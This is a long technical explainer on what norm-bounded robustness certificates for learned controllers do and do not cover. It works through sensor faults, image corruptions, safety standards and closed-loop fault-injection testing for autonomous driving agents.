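# Sensor faults and natural image corruptions that norm-bounded robustness certificates do not cover in learned control

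## What a robustness certificate for an agent's observations promises

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine, such as a robot arm, drone or car, using a rule learned from data or practice. The rule is usually a neural network, a chain of layers that each multiply their inputs by stored weights, sum the results and apply a simple non-linear function. These networks can react sharply to tiny changes in input, and since about 2017 researchers have shown that small, deliberately chosen changes to what a controller senses can ruin its behaviour. One response is the robustness certificate, a mathematical proof that the controller's output stays the same, or nearly so, for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Sensors also go wrong without an attacker, as when lenses get dirty, gauges drift or readings arrive late, and whether a certificate helps in these cases depends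 on whether it covers the resulting changes in input.

### The control loop and the wrong observation

At each time step, sensors deliver an observation of the world's current state. The policy (the network) turns the observation into an action, which moves the world into a new state. A reward function written by the designer gives each step a numerical reward. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 per step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the return. The agent is whatever carries out the policy.

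A wrong observation and a changed world are different problems. If a satellite receiver places a car two metres to the left of its true position, the observation is false but the road is unchanged. If the road ices over, the observation may still be accurate, but the same action now has a different effect. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes wrong observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An imaginary adversary ν replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), chosen from a permitted set B(s). The policy acts on ν(s), but the environment transitions from s. Models of a changed world instead let the adversary alter the transitions, which suits a wrong mass or limb length.

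Zhang and colleagues motivate the model with natural measurement errors and equipment inaccuracy as well as malicious attacks, and they open with the example of a car that hits a wall because of an error in its GPS coordinates. The adversary represents the worst observation error that B(s) allows. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that the older theory of partial observability cannot express this, because it assigns fixed probabilities to each observation, whereas here the observation depends on the adversary's strategy.

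The 2020 paper gives a toy environment with three states and two actions. The best policy without an adversary has a discounted return of 100, but an adversary that can report any state as any other cuts that policy's return to 0. A policy that chooses actions by coin toss ignores its observations, so the adversary can't affect it, but its return is only 50.

### Norms and norm balls

Nearly everything then depends on B(s), and the usual choice is a norm ball. Take an observation of three numbers, (2.0, 1.0, −0.5), and suppose the sensors deliver (2.1, 0.9, −0.45) instead. The error is (0.1, −0.1, 0.05), and there are several ways to measure its size:

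- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single error, here 0.1.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.15.
- The ℓ0 "norm" (not strictly a norm) counts the entries that changed, here 3.

An error of (0, 0, 0.5) has size 0.5 in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and size 1 in ℓ0, which counts the nonzero entries. The norm ball of radius ε around an observation contains every observation whose error has size at most ε. It is a box in ℓ∞ and a round ball in ℓ2. In ℓ0, it allows changes of any size to at most ε entries.

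Researchers decide which changes count as "small" when they choose a norm and a bound ε. For Atari video games, a standard test, Zhang and colleagues scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and set ε = 1/255 in ℓ∞. Every pixel may change, but by at most one of its 255 brightness steps. On an 84 by 84 pixel image, changing every pixel by one step has an ℓ2 length of about 0.33, while turning a single black pixel white has an ℓ2 length of 1.

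### From a ball to a proof

No one can test every point in a ball, so a certificate needs bounds. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose one layer scores two actions from the three readings x₁, x₂ and x₃:

- brake = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃
- coast = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃

At (2.0, 1.0, −0.5), the scores are 4.0 for braking and 2.5 for coasting, so the policy brakes. If each reading can be off by up to 0.1, a score can change by at most 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights in its row. That sum is 4 in both rows, so each score can change by at most 0.4. The braking score stays between 3.6 and 4.4, and the coasting score between 2.1 and 2.9. The lowest braking score exceeds the highest coasting score, which certifies that no error in the ball can change the action.

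With ε = 0.2 the ranges become 3.2 to 4.8 and 1.7 to 3.3, which overlap, so the proof fails. But the action still cannot change. Subtracting the other action's row from braking's gives braking a lead of −x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃, which is 1.5 here and can shrink by at most 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The interval calculation is too loose to show this because it allows the same reading to be too high in one row and too low in the other. A failed certificate therefore does not prove that the action can change. In a deeper network, the ranges pass through a non-linear function (commonly ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so −0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0 to 0.6) and then the next layer, and the looseness accumulates. Tighter methods, known as convex relaxations, account for some of the dependencies between values and take a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

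Randomized smoothing takes a statistical route. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CROP*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the observation many times, average the network's scores for each action, and act on the averages. Averaging over noise limits how fast the scores can change with the input, so a clear lead at one point guarantees a lead nearby. If p₁ and p₂ are the averaged scores of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action holds within an ℓ2 radius of

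(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.4 the radius is about 0.055. Since the averages come from samples, the certificate holds with a chosen confidence and not with certainty, and it belongs to the smoothed policy, not to the network that went in.

In operation, the agent has only the observation its sensor delivers, not the true one. If the error is within ε, a certificate computed around the delivered observation also covers the true one. But the computation does not check this condition, so the same delivered observation gets the same certificate whether the camera is working or broken.

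### Three kinds of agent

Certificates are usually useless for standard agents, which are trained without any robustness method. On four Atari games, Zhang and colleagues could not certify any of the actions of standard deep Q-networks (DQNs) at ε = 1/255. A DQN estimates the return Q(s, a) that will follow each action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

An adversarially trained agent practises on observations from an attack algorithm that searches a norm ball for the worst case. A certified-trained agent learns from a loss (the quantity that training reduces) that includes provable bounds on the network's outputs over the ball. The label "certified-trained" describes only the loss. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues avoid the common phrase "certified defense" because such training gives no certificate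 for data that nobody has yet checked.

Two losses recur in this field. SA-DQN, from Zhang and colleagues, adds to the ordinary DQN loss a weighted penalty

R(θ) = Σₛ max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a⋆)], −c }.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the sum runs over a batch of observations s, and a⋆ is the action with the highest score at the clean s. The inner maximum, taken over all ŝ in the ball B(s) and all actions a other than a⋆, is the largest lead that any rival action can gain over a⋆. Widening the margin beyond the small positive constant c does not reduce the penalty further. In the braking example, the interval bound on the rival's lead is 2.9 − 3.6 = −0.7 at ε = 0.1 and 3.3 − 3.2 = +0.1 at ε = 0.2. With c = 0.5, training would leave the weights unchanged at ε = 0.1 and push the scores apart at ε = 0.2.

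An agent is adversarially trained if its training finds the inner maximum with a gradient attack, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in a harmful direction and stays inside the ball. It is certified-trained if its training uses a convex relaxation instead. Zhang and colleagues built both kinds. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, both kept a perfect 21 under attack, but all of the certified-trained agent's actions were certified and none of the adversarially trained agent's were. An agent trained with a cruder method, which simply attacked half of the training frames, scored 10.1 without an attack and −21 with one.

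RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, mixes two terms:

L = κ·L_nom + (1 − κ)·L_adv

L_nom is the ordinary loss and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. For DQN the adversarial term L_adv is the average over training steps of

Σ_y Qdiff(y) · Ovl(y),

where y runs over the possible actions and a is the action taken. Qdiff(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) measures how much worse y is. Ovl(y) = max(0, U(y) − L(a) + η) measures the overlap of the ranges, with U(y) the upper bound on the score of y over the ball, L(a) the lower bound on the score of a, and η a safety margin equal to half of Qdiff(y). For coasting in the example, Qdiff is 1.5 and η is 0.75. The penalty is 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 at ε = 0.1, and 1.5 × 0.85 = 1.275 at ε = 0.2. The weighting lets nearly equal actions overlap freely, since swapping them does little harm.

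Oikarinen and colleagues compared the resulting agents under PGD attacks, all robust ones trained at ε = 1/255:

| Game | Agent | No attack | Attack, ε = 1/255 | Attack, ε = 5/255 | Actions certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 | 0% |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 100% |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
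| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 99.4% |

Both methods work very well inside the training radius, but the certificate predicts performance poorly beyond it. On Pong, the agent with every action certified collapses at five times the radius, while the one with fewer certified actions does not. Wu and colleagues measured certified radii by smoothing instead and found the largest ones for RADIAL on Freeway and for SA-DQN with convex relaxation on Pong, so neither loss is best on every game. These experiments did not test how such agents perform under dirt, glare or blur.

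### One action or a whole episode

All the certificates so far concern one action at one step, but operators care about the return, which is harder to certify. If every action in an episode has a certificate and the environment responds predictably, the certificates cover the whole episode from that starting point. Otherwise, certifying the return requires following every action that remains possible. Twenty uncertified steps with three possible actions each produce 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. Even on Pong, Zhang and colleagues could certify the return only for the starting points they tested.

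With continuous actions, such as motor torques, the per-step certificate is weaker because it only limits how far the action can move. For a simulated two-legged walker, Zhang and colleagues reduced the bound on that movement from 2.484 to 0.169, with each torque scaled to lie between −1 and 1. They did not turn this into a bound on return, because that requires knowing how the body responds. They do prove a general theorem that the loss of return is at most a constant times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 19,802, while the return cannot exceed 100. The theorem is a good reason to penalise shifts in the policy, but it guarantees nothing useful unless the largest shift is below about half a per cent.

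*CROP* gives lower bounds on an agent's return. One of its methods searches all the action sequences that observation errors up to a given size could cause and reports the lowest return, but it requires a deterministic environment. Its other methods add noise to the observations throughout the episode and bound the average or median return of the noisy policy.

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, work with whole-episode noise too. If the noisy agent reaches a given return with probability at least P, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

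Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ),

where τ is the ℓ2 size of all the errors in the episode taken together. With P = 95% and σ = 0.2, the guarantee falls to 74% at τ = 0.2 and to 36% at τ = 0.4. The budget is shared, which matters for any error that persists: spread evenly over 400 steps, τ = 0.4 leaves 0.02 per step. CAMP itself is a training method that enlarges the certified radius, and it reaches up to twice the certified return of earlier training with plain noise.

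### Still a ball in 2026

Recent work has changed the quantity being bounded more than the set of perturbations the bound covers. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) replaces the average return with a measure that also penalises its variance, but keeps an ℓp ball over the episode. Cautious training generally raised the certified bounds, most clearly at large radii, but too much caution lowered them. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead starts from the probabilities of each observation and computes how far they can deviate before a given policy stops being acceptable. Its main definition excludes any observation that had zero probability in the original model.

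Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, describe a single ℓp ball as still the most widely used model of observation errors, and they show why using one radius for all of a robot's readings works badly. They took a trained policy for a simulated one-legged hopper, which earned a reward of about 3,548 without errors, and added a constant offset to one of its eleven readings at a time. With an offset of 0.4, the policy still earned 3,584 when the error was in the torso's angle, but only 1,094 when it was in the torso's height and 415 when it was in its angular velocity. A tester who uses a single radius must therefore either allow errors in angular velocity that ruin performance or choose a radius so small that it hardly tests the angle. Chen, Liu and Katz propose a box with a separate side length for each reading, recomputed at every state, as a tool for testing and not as a certificate.

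## Listing sensor faults and checking which ones a certificate covers

A builder has to know what errors the sensors make before choosing a radius, or a separate limit for each reading as Chen, Liu and Katz propose. About ten simple formulas describe most of these errors. Each formula gives a condition for the faulty observation to lie inside the norm ball, so the builder can check which faults a certificate covers.

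### A formula for each fault

In the table below, x is the value a working sensor would give, y is the value the faulty sensor gives, and t is the number of time steps since the fault began. For images, x(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The conditions use absolute values, so a bias of −0.1 counts as 0.1.

| Fault | What the sensor delivers | Inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε when |
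|---|---|---|
| Bias | y(t) = x(t) + b | b ≤ ε |
| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + r·t | r·t ≤ ε, so only until t = ε/r |
| Scale error | y(t) = (1 + k)·x(t) | k·x(t) ≤ ε |
| Stuck value | y(t) = x(0) | the true value stays within ε of x(0) |
| Dropout | y(t) = c, often 0 | the true value lies within ε of c |
| Delay of d steps | y(t) = x(t − d) | the true value changed by at most ε in d steps |
| Occlusion | y(i, j) = o on covered pixels, x(i, j) elsewhere | every covered pixel was already within ε of the colour o |
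| Blur | y(i, j) = weighted average of x around (i, j) | no pixel differs from its local average by more than ε |
| Brightness | y(i, j) = x(i, j) + β | β ≤ ε |
| Contrast | y(i, j) = ½ + α·(x(i, j) − ½) | 1 − α ≤ 2ε, if the image contains pure black or white |
| Geometric shift | y(i, j) = x(i − u, j − v) | pixels u rows and v columns apart differ by at most ε |

A camera cannot deliver pixel values below 0 or above 1, so a large brightness or contrast change also cuts off values outside that range. The condition for coverage depends on the fault alone only for bias and brightness. For most other faults, it depends on the scene or on how the machine moves. For example, a camera stuck on one frame still delivers a correct image if nothing in view moves, but on a moving car its image is badly wrong within a few frames.

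### Five origins

The formulas leave out a fault's cause, which determines how long the fault lasts and which other sensors share it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of a vehicle's outward-facing sensors by root cause. These sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The paper counts natural corruptions such as fog as faults, along with broken parts. Its accompanying toolkit has 94 routines that insert these faults into recorded driving data.

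| Origin | Examples | Usual course over time | Routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | dead pixels, cracked lens, fading lidar laser | permanent or slowly worsening | 26 |
| Environmental | rain, fog, low sun, mud on the lens, radar echoes off walls | often transient | 34 |
| Calibration | misaligned radar, wrong white balance, thermal drift | permanent, with a gradual or sudden start | 9 |
| Software | lost data packets, wrong timestamps, crashed driver program | from momentary to permanent | 16 |
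| Synergistic | cracked lens that lets in moisture, faulty lidar scanner in fog | a lasting defect that varies with conditions | 9 |

"Software" here means the sensor's firmware and drivers, and excludes mistakes by the neural network that reads the data. "Synergistic" faults are combinations whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Possenti and colleagues derived these by combining single faults from the other categories, so the list describes possible faults without giving their frequency.

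A fault's origin does not determine its formula, or the reverse. In the toolkit, both a lidar and a camera can produce stuck values by repeating their last good frame. The lidar does so because of failing electronics, which is a hardware fault, and the camera because its driver has crashed, which is a software fault. When a lidar's driver crashes, the routine delivers an empty point cloud instead, which is a dropout. Heat can cause a hardware fault by warping a radar's housing or a calibration fault by slowly shifting the settings.

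Modelling one cause can also take several formulas. For fog, the toolkit multiplies the strength of a lidar echo from distance r by exp(−2qr), where q measures fog density, and deletes every echo from beyond 3.912/q. With q = 0.02 per metre, an echo from 50 m keeps about 14% of its strength, and echoes from beyond 196 m disappear. The first effect is a scale error that depends on distance, and the second is a dropout.

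Most routines have four severity levels, from mild to extreme, but Possenti and colleagues did not calibrate these levels against measurements of damaged sensors. A builder therefore has to base the certified radius on the sensor's specification or on measurements of that sensor in use, not on the toolkit's "moderate" setting.

### How two safety standards divide the faults

Two international standards for road vehicles divide these causes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, addresses hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware failures, such as a light detector that loses sensitivity, and systematic failures, such as a firmware crash.

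The second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing in the system has broken. It attributes them to "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits in what the technology can do. A triggering condition, such as an unusual scene, exposes these insufficiencies. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard also lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes, and calls these causes particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO 21448 therefore covers a policy that misreads a glare-filled image from a working camera.

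Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262 and environmental faults to ISO 21448, and place synergistic faults between the two. But they note that miscalibration from ageing may fall under either standard, depending on the analysis, and ISO lists weather and electromagnetic interference under both. A third standard, ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks.

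An observation certificate applies to all three, because it holds for any error up to a set size, whatever the cause. A safety case still has to show that the errors from each cause stay within that size, and no such limit exists for a lens crack or a crashed sensor driver.

### A wrong observation or a changed world

Researchers in reinforcement learning divide the same events in another way. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, identify five parts of the interaction that can change, either between training and use or during operation:

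- the state in which an episode starts
- the observation mechanism p(o | s), the probability of observation o when the true state is s
- the implementation of the policy, for example on hardware that rounds its numbers more coarsely
- the transition from one state to the next
- the reward

An observation certificate concerns only the second part. In this scheme, a camera knocked out of position is a change in the observation mechanism. Weather that stays constant throughout an episode is part of the starting state, and light that changes during the episode is part of the transitions. Possenti and colleagues would count rain as a sensor fault whether or not it changes during the episode.

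Both views are reasonable, since a camera that shows falling rain is recording the scene accurately, while drops on its lens distort the image. Whether the certificate applies depends only on the change in pixel values.

Wibowo and colleagues give an example of a fault that the observations alone do not reveal. At first, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so a monitor that tracks only how often each image occurs detects nothing unusual until the agent moves. Each image is also normal, so a certificate computed around it looks as good as before.

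Wibowo and colleagues also classified eleven studies of robust or adaptive agents by the part each one changed. None tested a change in the observation mechanism. Wibowo and colleagues chose the studies as illustrations, so this does not show that such tests are rare, but it shows how easily a claim of "robustness to distribution shift" can leave out sensors.

### Measuring image faults against the certified radius

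The table compares some ordinary image changes with the Atari radius of 1/255 in ℓ∞, on an 84-by-84 image (7,056 pixels).

| Change | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 1/255 brighter (the certified radius) | 0.004 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Every pixel 20/255 brighter | 0.078 | 6.6 | 100% |
| Contrast cut by 10% in a black-and-white image | 0.05 | 4.2 | 100% |
| Averaging over 3×3 pixels, across one straight black–white edge | 0.33 | 4.3 | 2.4% |
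| Black 10×10 patch over white pixels | 1 | 10 | 1.4% |
| White 2×2 ball on black, moved by one pixel | 1 | 2 | 0.06% |

Everything below the first row lies outside the certified ℓ∞ ball. The brightness change, which a person might barely notice, is 20 times the certified radius. A contrast change would have to be smaller than 0.8% to stay inside. The patch and the moved ball each change at least one pixel from white to black, so both reach an ℓ∞ distance of 1, the largest possible.

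A policy may still handle a fault that lies outside the ball, but the certificate does not establish whether it does. For example, a uniform brightness change is only one of the many directions an attacker could choose, and a policy may handle it well.

The distances also predict harm poorly. The moved ball has a smaller ℓ2 distance than the brightness change, but in a game like Pong the agent's correct action depends on the ball's position, not the overall brightness. Similarly, blur can harm a robot policy more than a brightness change with a larger distance.

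A small geometric shift in what an agent observes can sharply lower its success rate. Wibowo and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where each agent saw only the cells around it. After 250 episodes, they shifted this local view by one cell along both axes and let training continue. A DQN's success rate averaged 96% over the 50 episodes before the shift and 44% over the 150 episodes after it. Agents trained with PPO averaged 73% before and 76% after, but they were still improving when the shift came. The same shift can therefore affect two learners very differently, so its size alone does not predict the harm.

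### Readings that leave the ball as the vehicle moves

For a single number such as speed, one often has to work out when the fault's error exceeds the certified radius. Suppose a policy has a certified radius of 0.5 m/s for speed and receives ten readings a second. The speedometer sticks at 10 m/s just as the car begins to accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Time since sticking | True speed | Reading | Error | Inside the ball? |
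|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 m/s | 10 m/s | 0 | yes |
| 0.2 s | 10.4 m/s | 10 m/s | 0.4 m/s | yes |
| 0.3 s | 10.6 m/s | 10 m/s | 0.6 m/s | no |
| 1 s | 12.0 m/s | 10 m/s | 2 m/s | no |
| 5 s | 20.0 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | no |

The closed loop makes this worse because the fault causes motion that enlarges the error. If the policy's target is 15 m/s, it keeps accelerating because the reading never rises, and it passes the target after 2.5 seconds. At a steady 10 m/s, the stuck gauge would have been correct, and nobody could have told from the speed alone that it was broken.

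A scale error depends on speed in a similar way. A 2% error is 0.2 m/s at 10 m/s in town, which is inside the ball, and 0.6 m/s at 30 m/s on a motorway, which is outside it. A drift of 0.01 m/s per second stays inside the ball for the first 50 seconds. A certificate test on a short drive in town would therefore find both faults inside the ball.

The effect of a delay depends on which quantity arrives late. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit delays camera and lidar frames by 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second. If the car is accelerating at 2 m/s², the same delays make a speed reading wrong by 0.2 to 1.6 m/s, so the errors from the shorter delays stay inside the ball. If the car is approaching an obstacle at 15 m/s, they make the distance reading wrong by 1.5 to 12 m. For images, a delay of one frame is enough to put the delayed image at a distance of 1 from the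 current one if a white object has moved across a black background.

### What the ball does cover

Within its radius, a certificate's guarantee holds regardless of how likely each error is, how long it lasts or whether errors in different readings are related. It covers the rounding in an ordinary 8-bit camera (at most half a brightness step), a small bias, the early part of a slow drift and any noise with a hard limit below ε. If the certificate holds at every step, a policy with discrete actions takes exactly the actions it would take with perfect sensors.

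Sensor noise usually has no hard limit, however. Engineers commonly model it as Gaussian, and the more pixels an image has, the more likely it is that at least one takes an extreme value. To keep all 7,056 pixels within 1/255 with 99% probability, the noise must have a standard deviation of about a fifth of a brightness step. Stronger noise can be very harmful. In results that Wibowo and colleagues take from the Robust-Gymnasium benchmark, a PPO agent controlling a simulated running robot earned a return of 5,751 without noise and 901 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.10 on its observations.

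Errors inside the ball can still add up if some part of the system sums the readings. Suppose a vehicle estimates its position by multiplying each speed reading by the 0.1 seconds until the next one and adding the results. After 200 seconds it has added 2,000 readings. A constant bias of 0.05 m/s gives a position error of

0.05 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 10 m.

Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s partly cancels itself, so the typical error grows only with the square root of the number of readings:

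0.05 × 0.1 × √2,000 ≈ 0.22 m.

A speed certificate with a radius of 0.1 m/s covers the bias at all 2,000 steps. But if the policy also receives the estimated position, that input is wrong by 10 m by the end. A builder should therefore measure errors in the numbers that enter the policy, after any filtering or summing. Errors can also build up through continuous actions. If a bias turns the wheel slightly left at every step, the car will move far to the left, even though each turn is within what the certificate allows.

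A budget for the whole episode does not distinguish the two cases either. The constant bias has a total ℓ2 size of 0.05 × √2,000 ≈ 2.2, and the noise has nearly the same size on average, yet the position errors differ by a factor of 45.

### Why a larger radius does not solve the problem

Certifying a larger ball could cover more faults, but the task limits how large the ball can be. Suppose two states need different actions, and their correct observations, x₁ and x₂, are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint, (x₁ + x₂)/2, is then within ε of both. The policy can give only one response to that midpoint, which will be wrong for at least one of the states. So no policy, however it is trained, can be certified correct within radius ε of both observations.

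In Pong, suppose image x₁ shows a white ball that requires the paddle to go up, and image x₂ shows a white ball elsewhere that requires it to go down, both on a black background. The two images are a distance of 1 apart in ℓ∞. At ε = 0.5, the norm balls around them overlap, and both contain an image with two grey Pong balls. A certificate would need ε = 1 to cover a black patch over white pixels, and at that radius every norm ball contains every possible image.

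Changing the norm does not help. A radius of 100 pixels in ℓ0 covers any 10×10 patch, but it also covers moving a 2×2 game ball to any other place, which changes at most 8 pixels. An image that shows the game ball in both places is 4 pixels from each original.

The same trade-off applies to the speedometer. Suppose the car should brake above 14 m/s and accelerate below it, and speeds range from 0 to 30 m/s. No policy that sees only the speed reading can be certified correct at true speeds within ε of the threshold. With ε = 0.5 m/s, those speeds make up about 3% of the range, and mistakes so close to the threshold do little harm. With ε = 10 m/s, which is large enough to cover the stuck gauge's error after five seconds, they make up 67%.

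A constant policy avoids the overlap because it takes the same action everywhere, but it is useless. A high share of certified actions at a large radius is therefore desirable only if the agent still earns a good return.

A better solution is to give the policy more information. If the car has a second, independent speed sensor, a builder can allow an error of 10 m/s in the first reading and 0.5 m/s in the second. The policy can then still distinguish true speeds of 10 and 20 m/s, because the second readings are too far apart for the two boxes to overlap. Past observations can also help if the policy has a memory and the fault has not corrupted them.

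Comparing sensors to detect faults depends on the sensors not failing together. ISO describes a system that compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both go wrong in the same way, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system reports no fault. Possenti and colleagues similarly note that when cameras, lidar and radar are combined, delayed data and calibration errors can make the combined output wrong while each sensor still appears healthy.

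For some image faults, the ball is also much larger than it needs to be to cover the fault. A ball of radius 20/255 contains the uniform brightness change, but also every image in which each of the 7,056 pixels gets brighter or darker independently by that amount, including patterns that fade out a faint lane marking or add a false one. The brightness change has a single parameter, β, and certificates for whole-image changes bound such parameters directly instead of bounding every pixel separately.

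## Designing a fault-injection test and reading its results

A certificate does not cover most sensor faults, and the size of a fault predicts its harm poorly, so a builder has to measure each fault's effect. In fault injection, a tester corrupts the sensor data of a running agent and compares the outcome with a clean run. Most of this testing takes place in simulators, where crashes are harmless.

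### The test, step by step

The tester begins by writing down what goes wrong, where and when. For a driving agent with a wet camera lens, the plan might be:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault | blur |
| Entry point | the raw image, before the agent resizes it or combines it with earlier ones |
| Severity | averaging over 3, 5, 9 or 17 pixels |
| Onset | a random moment in half of the episodes, just before a junction in the rest |
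| Duration | 1 second, 5 seconds or the rest of the episode |

The point where a tester injects a fault matters because agents process their inputs. Many agents receive their last four images as a stack, so one bad frame stays in the observation for four steps. A tester who corrupts only one finished stack misses three of those steps.

The tester then runs the simulator twice with each random seed, once clean and once with the fault. The seed fixes chance events, such as where other cars appear. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes this design for camera failures. The injection code altered every image before passing it to the agent, and the traffic started from the same positions as in the clean runs. The fault needs its own random number generator, because drawing from the simulator's generator would change the traffic too.

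However, runs with the same seed can still differ. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scene five times with the same seed in CARLA, the standard open-source driving simulator. They got two different outcomes, scoring 53.7 and 32.2, because the physics diverged after a collision. Running some clean episodes twice with the same seed is worth doing to see how often the result changes without any fault.

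Task success and safety violations need separate counts. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, so a dangerous agent can score higher than a cautious one. When Bulat and colleagues blocked a road with two parked cars, the SimLingo agent hit them in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2, while the agents that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

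After testing each fault on its own, the tester combines them. Ten faults make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the tester starts with the most likely combinations. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, changed up to three of five driving conditions at once, such as season and time of day. Switching from day to night cut success by about 31%, and moderate rain cut it by about 7%. The effects were not additive. Some pairs of changes partly offset each other, while changing season and time of day together was especially harmful. These are changes in the scene, but the same design works for sensor faults.

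### Why corrupted recordings are not enough

A simpler method is to corrupt stored images and compare the agent's actions with those of the driver who made the recording. Suppose a smudge makes the agent steer 2 cm too far left per frame. In the recording, the next image is again taken from the centre of the lane, so the error never exceeds 2 cm. In closed loop, at ten frames a second, the car is 1 m off after five seconds unless it steers back. By then its camera shows views that the training data may hardly cover.

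The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that tests on recordings cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery. Because they miss recovery, these tests can also overstate the harm a fault causes. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues corrupted 30 consecutive throttle commands in one simulated run, and the driving system braked to cancel the extra speed. Recordings are still useful for quick screening, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change in closed-loop tests, even when the test on recordings uses safety-aware scores.

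### What driving tools inject, and where

An early tool, which Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) present in *AVFI*, works in CARLA and injects four classes of fault:

- data faults, in camera images, lidar, GPS or speed readings
- hardware faults, such as flipped bits in processors or corrupted control commands
- timing faults, which delay, drop or reorder data
- machine-learning faults, which add noise to the network's weights

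AVFI reports the share of missions completed, traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from injection to the first violation, which is how long a monitor would have to react. In early experiments, delaying the network's commands by up to two seconds sharply increased violations.

DriveFI, the tool behind the throttle experiment, corrupts a graphics processor's computations or the values that pass between software modules, such as the distance to an obstacle. On driving systems from Nvidia and Baidu, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazard, partly because fresh sensor data soon replaced the bad values. Jha and colleagues then used a probabilistic model to predict, for each frame of a clean run, whether a fault would make the car's stopping distance exceed the free distance ahead. This search took less than four hours and found 561 such faults in Baidu's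 system. In simulation, 460 of them led to a hazard, usually a collision with a pedestrian. The time of onset matters a great deal, since some faults removed the pedestrian from the system's internal map just after detection.

Recent tools add realistic hardware or simplify the faults. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, run the driving software on the kind of embedded computer a car would carry, while a simulator supplies the sensor data. They inject dropped frames, misaligned sensors and flipped bits. In hand-built reference tests, the effect of dropped camera frames on mission success depended heavily on the manoeuvre:

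| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames dropped | 10% of frames dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 54.6% |

FaultGene is a language model that writes fault-injection tests automatically. In its versions of the tests, the success rate for overtaking fell from 94.8% to 62.3%. Yuan and Kurdahi trained it on tests they had revised, sometimes by raising the fault's severity, until the fault degraded the driving. Revising tests this way helps to find weaknesses, but the failure rates may overstate how often a fault does harm.

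In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) use a tool that injects errors between perception and control by removing, adding, moving or delaying vehicles in the information that the control software receives. The method works for any sensor, but it cannot show whether a dirty lens would cause such an error. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. About 1% of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision, and the closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 m.

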